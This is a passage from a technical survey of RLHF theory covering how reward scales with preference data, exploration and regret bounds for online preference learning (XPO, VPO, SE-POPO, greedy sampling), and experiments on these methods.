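Most of these methods leave the developer to choose how far the policy may move from π0. Aouad and colleagues ask how this limit should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, each response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The policy's KL divergence from π0 may not exceed a budget K. They prove that n comparisons can raise the average true reward by at most

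σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pn)} ).

The limit from K follows from an inequality relating KL divergence to changes in the mean, since rewards under π0 are normal and π0 does not depend on them. The limit from n holds because at most 2n responses appear in the comparisons and all the others have average expected reward, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pn known responses. The best of m normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Comparing every pair within a set of about √(2n) responses comes within a constant factor of the bound.

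The model therefore predicts that returns grow very slowly with more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log n) by only 40%. The model also suggests a KL budget that grows like log(pn).

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses from a reference model for each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The table shows how much of the variation in peak reward each growth law explains (R²) for a Gibbs policy approximated by reweighting those samples.

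| Proxy size | Labels | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to n or √n. It is less certain whether the growth follows √(log n) or log n, because both fit the smallest proxies about equally well. The experiment also cannot fully test the recommended budget. The best of 8,192 samples has a KL divergence of about 8, while log n is 12.6 for the largest dataset, so the two are compatible only if p is below about 1%.

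The measured growth law is compatible with the earlier bounds of order √(d/n), because those bounds describe how quickly a learner's performance approaches that of a fixed policy, whereas the peak reward in this experiment has no fixed target. The underlying assumptions do conflict, however. With a linear reward, comparisons of some responses help estimate the rewards of others through shared features, whereas Aouad and colleagues model rewards as independent, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. Yet their proxies improved on entirely new prompts, which requires generalisation that their model leaves out.

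The model also does not produce the decline in true reward seen in overoptimisation. In the proof of the lower bound, a response's score is its expected reward given the comparisons. A response outside the dataset therefore gets the average score, and a policy's expected score equals its expected true reward, so a larger KL budget never lowers that reward. Trained reward models, however, can score unfamiliar text well above what the evidence supports.

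## Exploration and regret in online RLHF

A pessimistic learner avoids responses it has little data on. An online learner can ask annotators to compare those responses, so it does not need to start with data that cover the best policy. But it has to choose which responses they compare, and every poor policy it uses adds to its regret.

In an ordinary bandit problem, trying a response reveals its reward, perhaps with noise. A comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards, so the choice of the second response matters as much as the choice of the first. The second response can be too weak to be useful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with reward 0 beats one with reward 8 about once in 3,000 comparisons, and one with reward 10 about once in 22,000. Hundreds of comparisons with the weak response would give almost no evidence about which of the two strong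 ones is better. If annotators compare the strong ones directly, the better one wins 88% of the time.

### The elliptical potential

To bound regret, theorists count how often a new comparison can surprise a model that fits all the earlier ones. Let z_t be the feature difference in comparison t, with length at most 1, and let

Z_t = λI + Σ_(s<t) z_s z_sᵀ.

Unlike the data covariance Σ, Z_t is a sum, so it grows as data arrive. For any two weight vectors θ and θ′, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

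|(θ − θ′)·z_t| ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖_(Z_t) × ‖z_t‖_(Z_t⁻¹).

The left-hand side measures how much the two models disagree about the new comparison. The first factor on the right measures their disagreement on the earlier comparisons, plus a regularisation term. The second factor, ‖z_t‖_(Z_t⁻¹), is the elliptical potential. When it is small, two models that agree on the earlier comparisons must also agree on the new one.

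The potential cannot stay large for long. Suppose it exceeds c in N rounds, and discard all the other rounds, which can only raise the potentials of those that remain. Adding z zᵀ to a matrix Z multiplies its determinant by 1 + zᵀZ⁻¹z, so each remaining comparison multiplies the determinant by more than 1 + c². But the determinant starts at λ^d and, because every z has length at most 1, it cannot exceed (λ + N/d)^d. Therefore

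N log(1 + c²) ≤ d log(1 + N/(λd)).

The right-hand side grows only logarithmically in N, so N is bounded regardless of the number of rounds. With λ = 1, at most d comparisons can have a potential above 1, and at most about 650d can have a potential above 0.1. Xiong and colleagues use a closed-form version of this bound.

The same determinant argument shows that, for λ ≥ 1, the squared potentials over T rounds sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/(λd)). By Cauchy-Schwarz, the sum of the potentials is then at most of order √(dT), ignoring logarithms. If the loss in each round is at most the potential times a confidence width of order √d/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, the regret is at most of order d√T/γ. Regret bounds of order √T usually come from this argument or a variant of it.

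### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends the count to nonlinear rewards. It is defined using sequences of inputs, which in RLHF are prompts with a pair of responses. An input is a surprise if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ by more than ε on this one. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence in which every input is a surprise. For linear rewards it is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor in 1/ε.

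A class of rewards can be easy to fit but hard to explore. Suppose exactly one of a million responses to a prompt has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The class contains a million possible reward functions, one for each response, so the term log N in the earlier estimation bounds is only about 14. Its eluder dimension is nearly a million, because each failed try rules out only one response. Very flexible neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale, as they do with coverage, so these guarantees are useful only if the reward model generalises from some texts to others.

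### Online Iterative GSHF

Xiong and colleagues build an algorithm, Online Iterative GSHF, on the elliptical potential. It collects comparisons in batches of m using two policies. The main policy π_t exploits the current maximum-likelihood estimate by playing its Gibbs policy, with no exploration bonus. The other policy, called the enhancer, only gathers information, so its shortfall does not count towards the regret.

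Let φ(x,π) be the mean feature vector of π's responses to prompt x. The relative uncertainty of a policy π is

U_t(π) = average over prompts of ‖φ(x,π) − φ(x,π_t)‖_(Z_t⁻¹),

where Z_t now adds up the average outer product from each past batch. The enhancer maximises U_t(π) subject to

β E[KL(π‖π_t)] ≤ f·U_t(π),

where f is the confidence width. It may move away from the main policy only as far as the information it could gain justifies. At least one policy always meets this limit, because π_t itself does.

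The limit has this form because the best policy π⋆ then satisfies it with high probability. By the identity for the Gibbs policy, β E[KL(π⋆‖π_t)] is the amount by which π_t beats π⋆ under the estimated reward. Under the true reward π_t does not beat π⋆, so the whole advantage must come from estimation error, which is at most f·U_t(π⋆). The true gap of π_t also comes from errors in the same reward difference, so

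J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ f·U_t(π⋆) ≤ f·U_t(enhancer).

The last step holds because the enhancer is the most uncertain policy within the limit. If the main policy is poor, the enhancer's responses must therefore be informative. By the counting argument, U_t(enhancer) can exceed 1 in only about d batches, up to logarithms, and in any other batch the gap is at most f. Setting m = d/(γ²ε²) makes f of order ε. The theorem guarantees that some batch has a main policy with a regularised gap of order ε, after a total of

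d²/(γ²ε²)

comparisons, up to logarithms, and the learner picks that policy using validation data.

No initial dataset is necessary. The offline bound was of order dΛ(π⋆)²/(γ²ε²), where Λ(π⋆) is the coverage number of the best policy, so exploration gives the same bound as a dataset with a coverage number of √d, or 64 for d = 4,096. But the theorem requires an unrealistic number of batches, T. The condition is T ≥ d log T, which means about 44,000 batches for d = 4,096. (T is defined in print as the smallest value that meets this condition, which is 1, but the larger solution of T = d log T is evidently meant.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, each batch would contain the 10.6 million comparisons calculated earlier.

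A simpler version draws the second response from a fixed reference policy, usually π0. It suits cases where the initial dataset already shows how π⋆ differs from π0. As π_t approaches π⋆, new comparisons of π_t with π0 add data about that difference.

### The language-model experiments

U_t has no closed form for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues approximated the enhancer by best-of-8 sampling from the main policy. This keeps the KL divergence to at most about 1.2, consistent with the idea of a KL limit. However, it favours responses with high scores over those with uncertain scores, so the experiment tests iterative data collection more than the theorem's rule.

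They started from Zephyr-SFT-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and ran three iterations of DPO with labels from a 13-billion-parameter reward model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Preview on 805 prompts. The tuned model's length-adjusted win rate was 24.17%, well ahead of offline DPO's. The often-quoted figure of 34.79% comes from a later run with a stronger reward model, filtered prompts and extra prompts written by GPT-4, so exploration alone does not account for it. The GPT-4 version used as both opponent and judge dates from November 2023, and newer models have long surpassed it.

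A smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter model fixed the total number of labels at about 77,000. Offline DPO reached an average gold reward of 2.15. A learner that collected 52,000 of its labels during training, using π0 for the second response, reached 2.67. A third method generated new responses and labelled them with a reward model trained on the original data, reaching 2.59 without new gold labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on new responses, and less from new feedback. Longer responses may also have contributed, since the online learner's average response length grew from 161 in its first iteration to 263 in its third, compared with 241 for offline DPO.

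### Why sampling from the current policy can fail

The simplest online method repeats DPO on a growing dataset and samples both responses from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this method can fail for a very long time. For any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem where, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a regularised gap of at least 1/8. This is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at β = 0.01.

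The failure occurs because the KL penalty for a response with probability p under π0 grows like log(1/p), while the expected number of samples needed to see it grows like 1/p. Suppose the better of two responses has a reward 1 higher, π0 gives it with probability e^(−10), and β = 0.05. A policy that always gave this response would incur a penalty of 0.5, and its regularised objective would still be about 0.5 higher than π0's. A learner that samples from π0 until the response appears needs about 11,000 comparisons on average. The proposition's constants therefore understate the problem at moderate β.

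### Optimism inside the loss

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to the DPO loss:

DPO loss + α Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i).

Here ã_i is the second response in comparison i, which the learner draws from π0, and α > 0 sets the strength of the bonus. The learner minimises the sum, so among policies that fit the labels equally well, it prefers one that makes π0's responses less likely. The pessimistic method described earlier, which adds a supervised loss to DPO, has the opposite effect.

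The Gibbs formula shows why the new term is optimistic. If π_r is the Gibbs policy of reward r, then

β log π_r(a|x) = β log π0(a|x) + r(x,a) − V_r(x),

where V_r(x) is the best regularised value at prompt x under r. Averaging over responses from π0, a low value of log π_r means a high value of

G(r) = E[V_r(x)] − E_π0[r],

which is how far the best policy could improve on π0 if r were the true reward. The bonus therefore selects rewards that promise a large improvement. If the promise is correct, the policy does well. If it is wrong, the policy's responses disappoint the annotators and the labels correct the estimate.

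The gap of π_r splits exactly into two parts:

J(π⋆) − J(π_r) = [G(r⋆) − G(r)] + [E_(π_r)(r − r⋆) − E_π0(r − r⋆)].

The bonus keeps the first bracket small. The second is the error in the estimated reward difference between π_r and π0. XPO draws one response from each policy because comparing them measures this difference, while comparing two responses from π_r would not. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both responses from the current policy can lead to poor exploration at small β, even if π0 has good coverage.

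The remaining step is to show that small errors on earlier policies' responses imply small errors on the current policy's. For this, Xie and colleagues use coverability in place of the elliptical potential. The coverability coefficient C_cov is the largest density ratio between any policy in the class and a single data distribution, when that distribution is chosen to make this ratio as small as possible. It equals the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, however rarely π0 gives the better response. If the class contains every policy, C_cov is the number of possible responses, so for text it can be small only if the class is restricted.

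If the policy class Π contains π⋆, the best of XPO's policies over T rounds has a regularised gap of at most order

(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log(|Π|T/δ)/T),

up to logarithms. R_max is the largest possible reward, with the smallest at zero, and V_max bounds |β log(π/π0)|. Treating R_max and V_max as constants, the learner needs on the order of C_cov log|Π|/ε² comparisons. The factor e^(1/β) does not appear, so β can shrink towards zero and the bound then also covers expected true reward. The price is computational. The bonus makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls.

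In the XPO paper's experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three iterations of XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for the same procedure without the exploration bonus. According to the paper, retraining with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so this difference is weak evidence that the bonus helps.

### VPO online

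The online form of value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), by Cen, Mei and colleagues, applies nearly the same bonus to the reward model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes each round of online VPO as having three steps.

1. Sample both responses from the current policy and collect a label.
2. Choose the reward r that maximises the log-likelihood plus α times (max_π J_r(π) − E_cal[r]).
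3. Return the Gibbs policy of r.

E_cal averages over a fixed calibration policy. As in FREEHAND, subtracting this average cancels any constant added to the reward. If the calibration policy is π0, the bonus is αG(r), as in XPO. The important difference from XPO is that VPO samples its second response from the current policy.

VPO's guarantee assumes linear rewards, so the bound depends on the number of features instead of coverability. Li and Yan give VPO's regret as order √T, but with a factor exponential in quantities such as R_max/β. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, e^(R_max/β) is about 22,000.

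### The cost of a wide reward range

XPO's bound avoids e^(1/β) but still contains e^(2R_max), so the number of comparisons needed scales with e^(4R_max). As in the earlier bounds, this factor comes from the slope of the sigmoid, which is tiny when one response is far better than the other. XPO makes such comparisons more likely by drawing the second response from π0. As the policy improves, its responses beat those from π0 almost every time, so the comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further.

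Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential factor by repeatedly improving the sampler that the policy is compared against. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs for about R_max intervals. The sampler stays fixed within each interval, and each comparison pairs one of its responses with one from the current policy. The bonus favours a high predicted win rate against the sampler instead of a high predicted reward. At the end of the interval, a uniform mixture of the policies produced during it becomes the next sampler.

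The proof first converts win rates into rewards. Let a⋆ be the best response, a the learner's response and b the sampler's. If a is at most 1 better than b, then

r⋆(a⋆) − r⋆(a) ≤ 20R_max [P(a⋆ ≻ b) − P(a ≻ b)].

To see why, suppose the reward of a exceeds that of b by between 0 and 1. If the reward of a⋆ exceeds that of a by at most 1, both actions' rewards exceed b's by between 0 and 2. The sigmoid's slope is at least 0.105 on this range, so the shortfall in reward is at most ten times the shortfall in win rate. If the reward of a⋆ exceeds that of a by more than 1, its win rate against b is higher by at least σ(2) − σ(1) ≈ 0.15, and the shortfall in reward is at most R_max. Neither case involves an exponential factor.

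This works only when the sampler is already good. If the sampler is much worse than a⋆, a⋆ almost always beats it, and after enough rounds the learner finds a policy with nearly the same win rate. A response that beats another more than 73% of the time has a reward at least 1 higher. Each interval therefore improves the sampler by a constant amount, and about R_max intervals bring it close to the best policy.

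The resulting bound on the number of comparisons is of order dR_max⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the size of the reward class. The gap is measured in expected true reward, and β must shrink faster than 1/√T. The table compares only how the bounds depend on the reward range.

| R_max | Online Iterative GSHF (1/γ²) | XPO (e^(4R_max)) | SE-POPO (R_max⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
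| 1 | 26 | 55 | 1 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 490 million | 2 × 10^17 | 10 million |

A seventh power is still large, and at R_max = 5 it exceeds 1/γ². The theorem also assumes that the probability of each preference is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. A Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward does not satisfy this with the same d, because the sigmoid is not linear. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other classes by replacing d with a more general complexity measure, but the bound is polynomial in R_max only if that measure does not grow exponentially with the reward range.

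Their experiments support the choice of opponent more clearly than the full algorithm. In one test, they ran iterative DPO, drawing the second response from either the current policy or π0. After three iterations, the two versions beat π0 at similar rates, 91% and 89% respectively, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table swaps these two rewards, contradicting both the text and the main results.) Training against a weak opponent therefore taught the model little beyond how to beat that opponent. In the main comparison on AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO reached 40.1%, XPO 38.2% and iterative DPO 36.1%. Those differences are no larger than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues reported, and the tested version of SE-POPO used a simplified bonus to save computation.

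### Where the earlier bonuses go wrong

Li and Yan prove that the exponential factors in the bounds for VPO and XPO reflect a real limitation of the algorithms. Their example for VPO has three responses that π0 gives equally often. Response a₀ has reward 1, while a₁ and a₂ have reward 0. The calibration policy gives a₀ more than half the time. If the first round includes only a₁ and a₂, the data contain no evidence about a₀. The bonus measures improvement over the calibration policy, so the learner can raise it by estimating that a₀ has reward 0 and that a₁ or a₂ has the maximum reward. The next policy then gives a₀ with probability below e^(−R_max/β), and the learner keeps comparing a₁ with a₂, which does not correct the error. With probability at least 0.16, the regularised gap stays above 1/2 for ½e^(R_max/β) rounds, or about 11,000 rounds at R_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

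The obvious fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, as XPO does with π0. Li and Yan's other example shows how this fails. The three responses have rewards 0, R_max and R_max − 2, and π0 nearly always gives the worst. Both good responses beat it in every comparison the learner observes, so the learner rates them equally and gives each half the time. At β = 0.1, this lowers the regularised value by about 0.93. With probability at least 1/64, the failure lasts for ½e^(R_max) rounds, provided π0 is sufficiently concentrated on the worst response. XPO's guarantee also allows some samplers that change over time, such as a uniform mixture of past policies, which the example does not cover.

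Li and Yan's own rule compares one response from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and uses the current policy for calibration when it chooses the next reward. The bonus then directs the learner towards responses that are uncertain relative to the current policy, and the next comparison measures that same difference. For a single prompt with A responses, the regret is at most of order

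(τ + κ^β T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, R_max and log T.

The constants κ and τ describe how well π0 agrees with the annotators. Whenever the odds of preferring one response to another are at least τ, the other response is at most κ times as likely as the preferred one under π0. With κ and τ fixed, reaching an average gap of ε takes on the order of ε^(−(2+β)) rounds, which is ε^(−2.1) at β = 0.1. The dependence on A rules out direct use for text, and Li and Yan leave open the extension to many prompts.

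### Whether an exponential cost must remain

Li and Yan's lower bounds apply to particular ways of choosing comparisons, so they do not show that exponential factors in the regret are unavoidable for every algorithm. Xie and colleagues had called exponential dependence on R_max an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. SE-POPO is a counterexample when regret is measured in expected true reward, at least under its assumption of linear preferences. Li and Yan conjecture that with a KL penalty, regret must grow faster than √T to avoid exponential factors, but they do not know whether their own rate is optimal.

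For the regularised value, an example shows that some exponential dependence can be unavoidable. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, and the better one's reward is higher by either 10 or 12. Let β = 0.1, and let π0 make the better response e^110 times rarer than the other, which is roughly how rare a 100-token text is when π0 gives each token a probability of one third. The best regularised policy almost never gives the better response if the difference is 10, because the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward, but almost always gives it if the difference is 12. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its regularised value is at least 0.43 below the best possible in one of the two cases.

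The only informative comparison is between these two responses. The worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons in the first case and once in 163,000 in the second. After 10,000 comparisons, there is at least a 63% chance in either case that the better response has won every time, so the learner cannot tell from the labels which case it is in. Increasing both differences by 1, and making the better response rarer to match, multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about e. Choosing a different opponent does not help because there is no third response of intermediate quality.

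This is consistent with both positive results. In SE-POPO's theorem, β can shrink towards zero, which makes the better response the right choice in both cases. In Li and Yan's bound, κ^β is e^11 here, or about 60,000, unless τ is large enough to exclude the pair, in which case τ itself is exponentially large. A learner that chooses good opponents can therefore avoid the exponential scaling when it only has to find the best response, but nearly unanimous labels may not contain enough information to weigh a very large reward difference precisely against a very large KL penalty.

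## Logarithmic regret and greedy sampling

The usual bounds of order √T add up losses proportional to the estimation error, which is of order 1/√t after t rounds. With a KL penalty, the quadratic-error lemma makes each round's loss proportional to the squared error divided by β. Squared errors are of order 1/t, and

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≤ 1 + log T.

Over a million rounds, terms of size 1/√t add up to about 2,000 and terms of size 1/t to about 14.

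The lemma averages the squared error over responses from an intermediate Gibbs policy μ. Making this average shrink like 1/t is difficult because the learner does not know μ and so cannot sample from it.

### Optimism with a KL penalty

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with optimism. They assume that annotators rate single responses with independent noise, and that the true reward function takes values between 0 and 1 and is one of the N functions in the learner's class. Each round of their algorithm, KL-UCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"), has three steps.

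1. Fit a reward to all the ratings so far by least squares.
2. Add a bonus to each response, large enough that the resulting reward r̂ is at least r⋆ everywhere with high probability.
3. Sample a response from the Gibbs policy of r̂ and collect its rating.

The proof mirrors the one for pessimism. Because r̂ is now never below r⋆, the covariance in that argument changes sign, and the mean squared error is largest under the learner's own policy π̂ instead of under π⋆. Hence

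J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_π̂[(r̂ − r⋆)²].

A pessimistic learner needs data that cover the optimal policy π⋆, whereas an optimistic learner needs data that cover its own learned policy π̂, which it collects by sampling from π̂. KL-UCB therefore does not require the all-policy coverage that the two-stage scheme in Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper required.

The squared bonus at a response is of order log(NT/δ) times a squared uncertainty, which measures how far two reward functions can disagree there if they agree on past data. Over T rounds the squared uncertainties add up to at most d_R, a version of the eluder dimension. The regret is therefore of order

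(d_R/β) log(NT/δ).

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for problems with H steps, with an additional factor of H².

Calling the bound logarithmic slightly overstates it, because d_R usually grows with log T as well. For linear rewards, d_R and log N are both of order d log T, so the bound becomes d² log²T/β. With d = 4,096 and β = 0.1, reducing the average gap to 0.1 takes about 1.7 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A regret of order d√T gives the same number, because the target gap equals β. At a target of 0.01, the logarithmic bound gives 17 billion rounds and the d√T bound gives 170 billion.

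### Exact rates for multi-armed bandits

With one prompt and K responses, each with its own reward, this general bound is of order K² log²T/β. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduce K² to K in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. They use KL-UCB, adding a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/k) to the estimated reward of a response with k ratings and capping the sum at 1.

The loss in each round is then at most of order log(TK/δ)/β times the average of 1/k over the policy's responses. Each time the learner samples a response, that response's count k rises by one, so a single response contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T over the whole run. All K responses together contribute at most K(1 + log T), and the other logarithm, the factor log(TK/δ), comes from the bonus.

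The harmonic sum runs over the responses the learner sampled, but the loss averages over all those it might have sampled. A standard concentration inequality allows these to differ by order √T, which is too much for a logarithmic bound. Ji and colleagues show that the variance of the difference is no larger than the averaged sum X. Up to constants and smaller terms, this gives X ≤ K log T + √X, so X is of order K log T.

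They also prove that every method has a worst-case regret of at least order

(K/β) log(β²T/K) when β ≥ √(K/T).

Ji and colleagues' hard problems resemble the offline ones for tables of responses under a strong penalty. After t rounds the learner cannot detect reward differences of order √(K/t), and its mistakes add regret of order K/(βt) in that round. Summing over rounds gives the logarithm. The undetectable difference shrinks as t grows, but the true rewards must stay fixed, so Ji and colleagues draw the rewards from a uniform distribution over an interval, which contains hard-to-distinguish pairs at every scale.

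When β is below √(K/T), regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithms, the same as without a penalty. The logarithmic regime therefore begins after about K/β² rounds. Ji and colleagues simulated four responses over a million rounds, with β set to 0.2, 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and zero. For the positive values, K/β² is 100, 1,600, 40,000 and one million. With no penalty, the worst regret grew like √T throughout. With a penalty, its growth gradually slowed, and it slowed more at larger β.

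Logarithmic regularised regret does not imply low regret in expected true reward. In the earlier two-response problem, the best regularised policy fell short of the best expected reward by up to about 0.28β per round. At β = 0.1, that can add up to about 28,000 over a million rounds, even for a learner that knows the true reward. An ordinary bandit algorithm with regret of order √(KT) would have regret of about 1,400 times a constant over the same number of rounds.

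### Why a greedy learner still explores

Without a KL penalty, a learner that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward can get stuck. If the best response gets a low first rating by chance, the argmax policy may never try it again, in which case the same loss recurs every round. A Gibbs policy keeps some probability on every response that π0 can produce. For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r(x,a)/β) and the normaliser Z(x) both lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so the policy's density ratio to π0 lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The density ratio between any two Gibbs policies is therefore at most e^(2/β). If rewards span a range R, then R/β replaces 1/β in these exponents.

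*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to remove the bonus, so the learner never computes an uncertainty. In each round, it draws one response from the Gibbs policy π_t of its current reward estimate and another from π0. It then collects a preference label, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and updates the policy.

In the proof, the bound on the density ratio replaces the bonus. By the variance form of the lemma, the loss depends on how much the reward error varies across responses from μ. That variance is at most the mean squared error in the estimated reward difference between a response from μ and one from π0. Since μ gives no response more than e^(2/β) times as often as π_t does, this error is at most e^(2/β) times the error on the pairs that the learner collects. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the worst response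 beats the best 27% of the time, so π0 is not too weak an opponent.

The regret is again logarithmic, but the constant is much larger. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* traces the constant through the proof and finds that it is of order (d_R/β)e^(2/β) for Bradley-Terry labels, up to logarithms. Here d_R now refers to reward differences. Wu and colleagues also cover preferences with no underlying reward. The table shows how the constants depend on β for a reward range of 1.

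| β | Largest ratio to π0, e^(1/β) | Factor with optimism, 1/β | Factor with greedy sampling, e^(2/β)/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e ≈ 2.7 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 | 10 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.05 | e²⁰ ≈ 490 million | 20 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |

### Greedy sampling without the eluder dimension

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes d_R from the bound. Its argument for ratings is short. By the density-ratio limit, the squared error under μ is at most e^(2/β) times the squared error under any earlier policy, and so at most e^(2/β) times the average over all t − 1 of them. The least-squares fit keeps the total squared error over those policies below 72 log(2NT³/δ). The error under μ is therefore at most

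72 e^(2/β) log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1),

and summing over rounds gives regret of order

(1/β) e^(2/β) log T log(NT/δ).

The same order holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons.

In the earlier example with one good response among a million, the eluder dimension of nearly a million therefore drops out of the bound, although the greedy learner doesn't search any faster. If π0 is uniform and β = 1, the learner gains almost nothing by finding the good response, because the best regularised policy gives it only about e times in a million. Even the untuned π0 has a regularised gap of only about 0.0000007.

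The explicit constants are also large. For this class, with δ = 0.05 and β = 1, the bound over a million rounds is about 465,000. At β = 1 the regularised gap of π0 is never more than 1/8, so a learner that ignored every rating and kept sampling from π0 would have regret of at most 125,000.

The bound for greedy sampling is smaller than the one for optimism when e^(2/β) log T is less than d_R. For 4,096 linear features and a million rounds, d_R is at most roughly 45,000 by the determinant argument, so the greedy bound can be smaller only when β is above about 0.25.

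The paper's simulation shows the same trade-off. It has three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and runs for 5,000 rounds with β between 2 and 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB under strong and moderate penalties, but KL-UCB overtook it as the penalty weakened. With only five candidate functions, there is little to learn, so a bonus designed for the worst case may cause more exploration than necessary.

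### Other penalties

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), Wu, Shi and colleagues extend logarithmic regret to penalties of the form E_π0[f(u)], where u is the density ratio π/π0. Their optimistic algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret is of order

(C_f d_R/β) log(NT/δ),

where C_f is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over the density ratios that optimal policies for the class can have. (The paper writes C_f in terms of the inverse of f′, which comes to the same thing.)

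| Penalty | f(u) | 1/(u f″(u)) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | u |
| Reverse KL plus χ² | u log u + (u − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2u) |
| Reverse plus forward KL | u log u − log u | u/(1 + u) |

For reverse KL, the constant is 1 and the bound matches KL-UCB's. For forward KL, the constant is the largest density ratio, which has no general limit. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, the best forward-KL policy gave 90% probability to a response that π0 gave 0.1%, so C_f is at least 900. The two mixed penalties have constants below 1, but the improvement can be negligible because, with the χ² term, 1/(1 + 2u) is close to 1 for any response that the policy makes much rarer.

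A second algorithm replaces the bonus with a sampling rule. It draws responses in proportion to π0/f″(u), which favours those whose probabilities would change most if the estimated reward changed. For reverse KL, this distribution is the Gibbs policy. In some rounds, the algorithm instead compares a response from a version of the distribution tilted towards high estimated rewards with one from a version tilted towards low estimated rewards.

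The second algorithm's gap is of order d/(βT) for reverse KL, where d is the number of reward parameters. This result is asymptotic and gives no minimum T, so it may apply only after a very long initial phase. In simulations with 10 responses and 25 dimensions, the second algorithm did better than the optimistic one, and plain greedy sampling was competitive with both.

### Counting only the top-ranked response

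Regularised regret penalises every inaccuracy in the policy's probabilities. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead uses what he calls temperature-zero regret, which measures only the shortfall of the response that the learned reward ranks first. The learner still collects comparisons by sampling both responses from its current Gibbs policy, but the quality of those responses is not included in the regret.

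Kang assumes that the reward class is compact and that, under every reward function in it, the best response to almost every prompt has a reward at least a fixed margin above the others. Once the estimation errors are below half that margin, the learned reward ranks the best response first and the loss is zero. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the total expected loss stays bounded however long training lasts. With a fixed dataset from π0, the expected loss also falls exponentially, so order log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε.

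The margin condition is much stronger than it looks. Suppose one reward function in the class ranks A first and another ranks B first. Any continuous path between them within the class passes through a function under which two responses tie for best. A ball of linear rewards, or a class of neural networks whose weights range over a connected set, therefore meets the condition only if all its members agree on the best response to almost every prompt. The theorem suits a finite list of clearly different reward functions.

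The finite total can also be very large. For pairwise comparisons and centred rewards of size at most B, its main term grows like e^(8B/β). If the reward range is 1, B is at least 1/2, so this factor is at least e^(4/β), or 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1. The offline bound has no such factor, because neither the data from π0 nor the final ranking depends on β.

Kang's simulation used linear rewards, six responses, and β values of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Cumulative temperature-zero regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. As Kang notes, the fitted class contains the zero reward, which violates the margin condition, so the simulation does not test the theorem. The problem was also easy, since the best response's reward exceeded the second-best's by 1.9 on average, enough for annotators to prefer it about 87% of the time.

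### Logarithmic regret at small β

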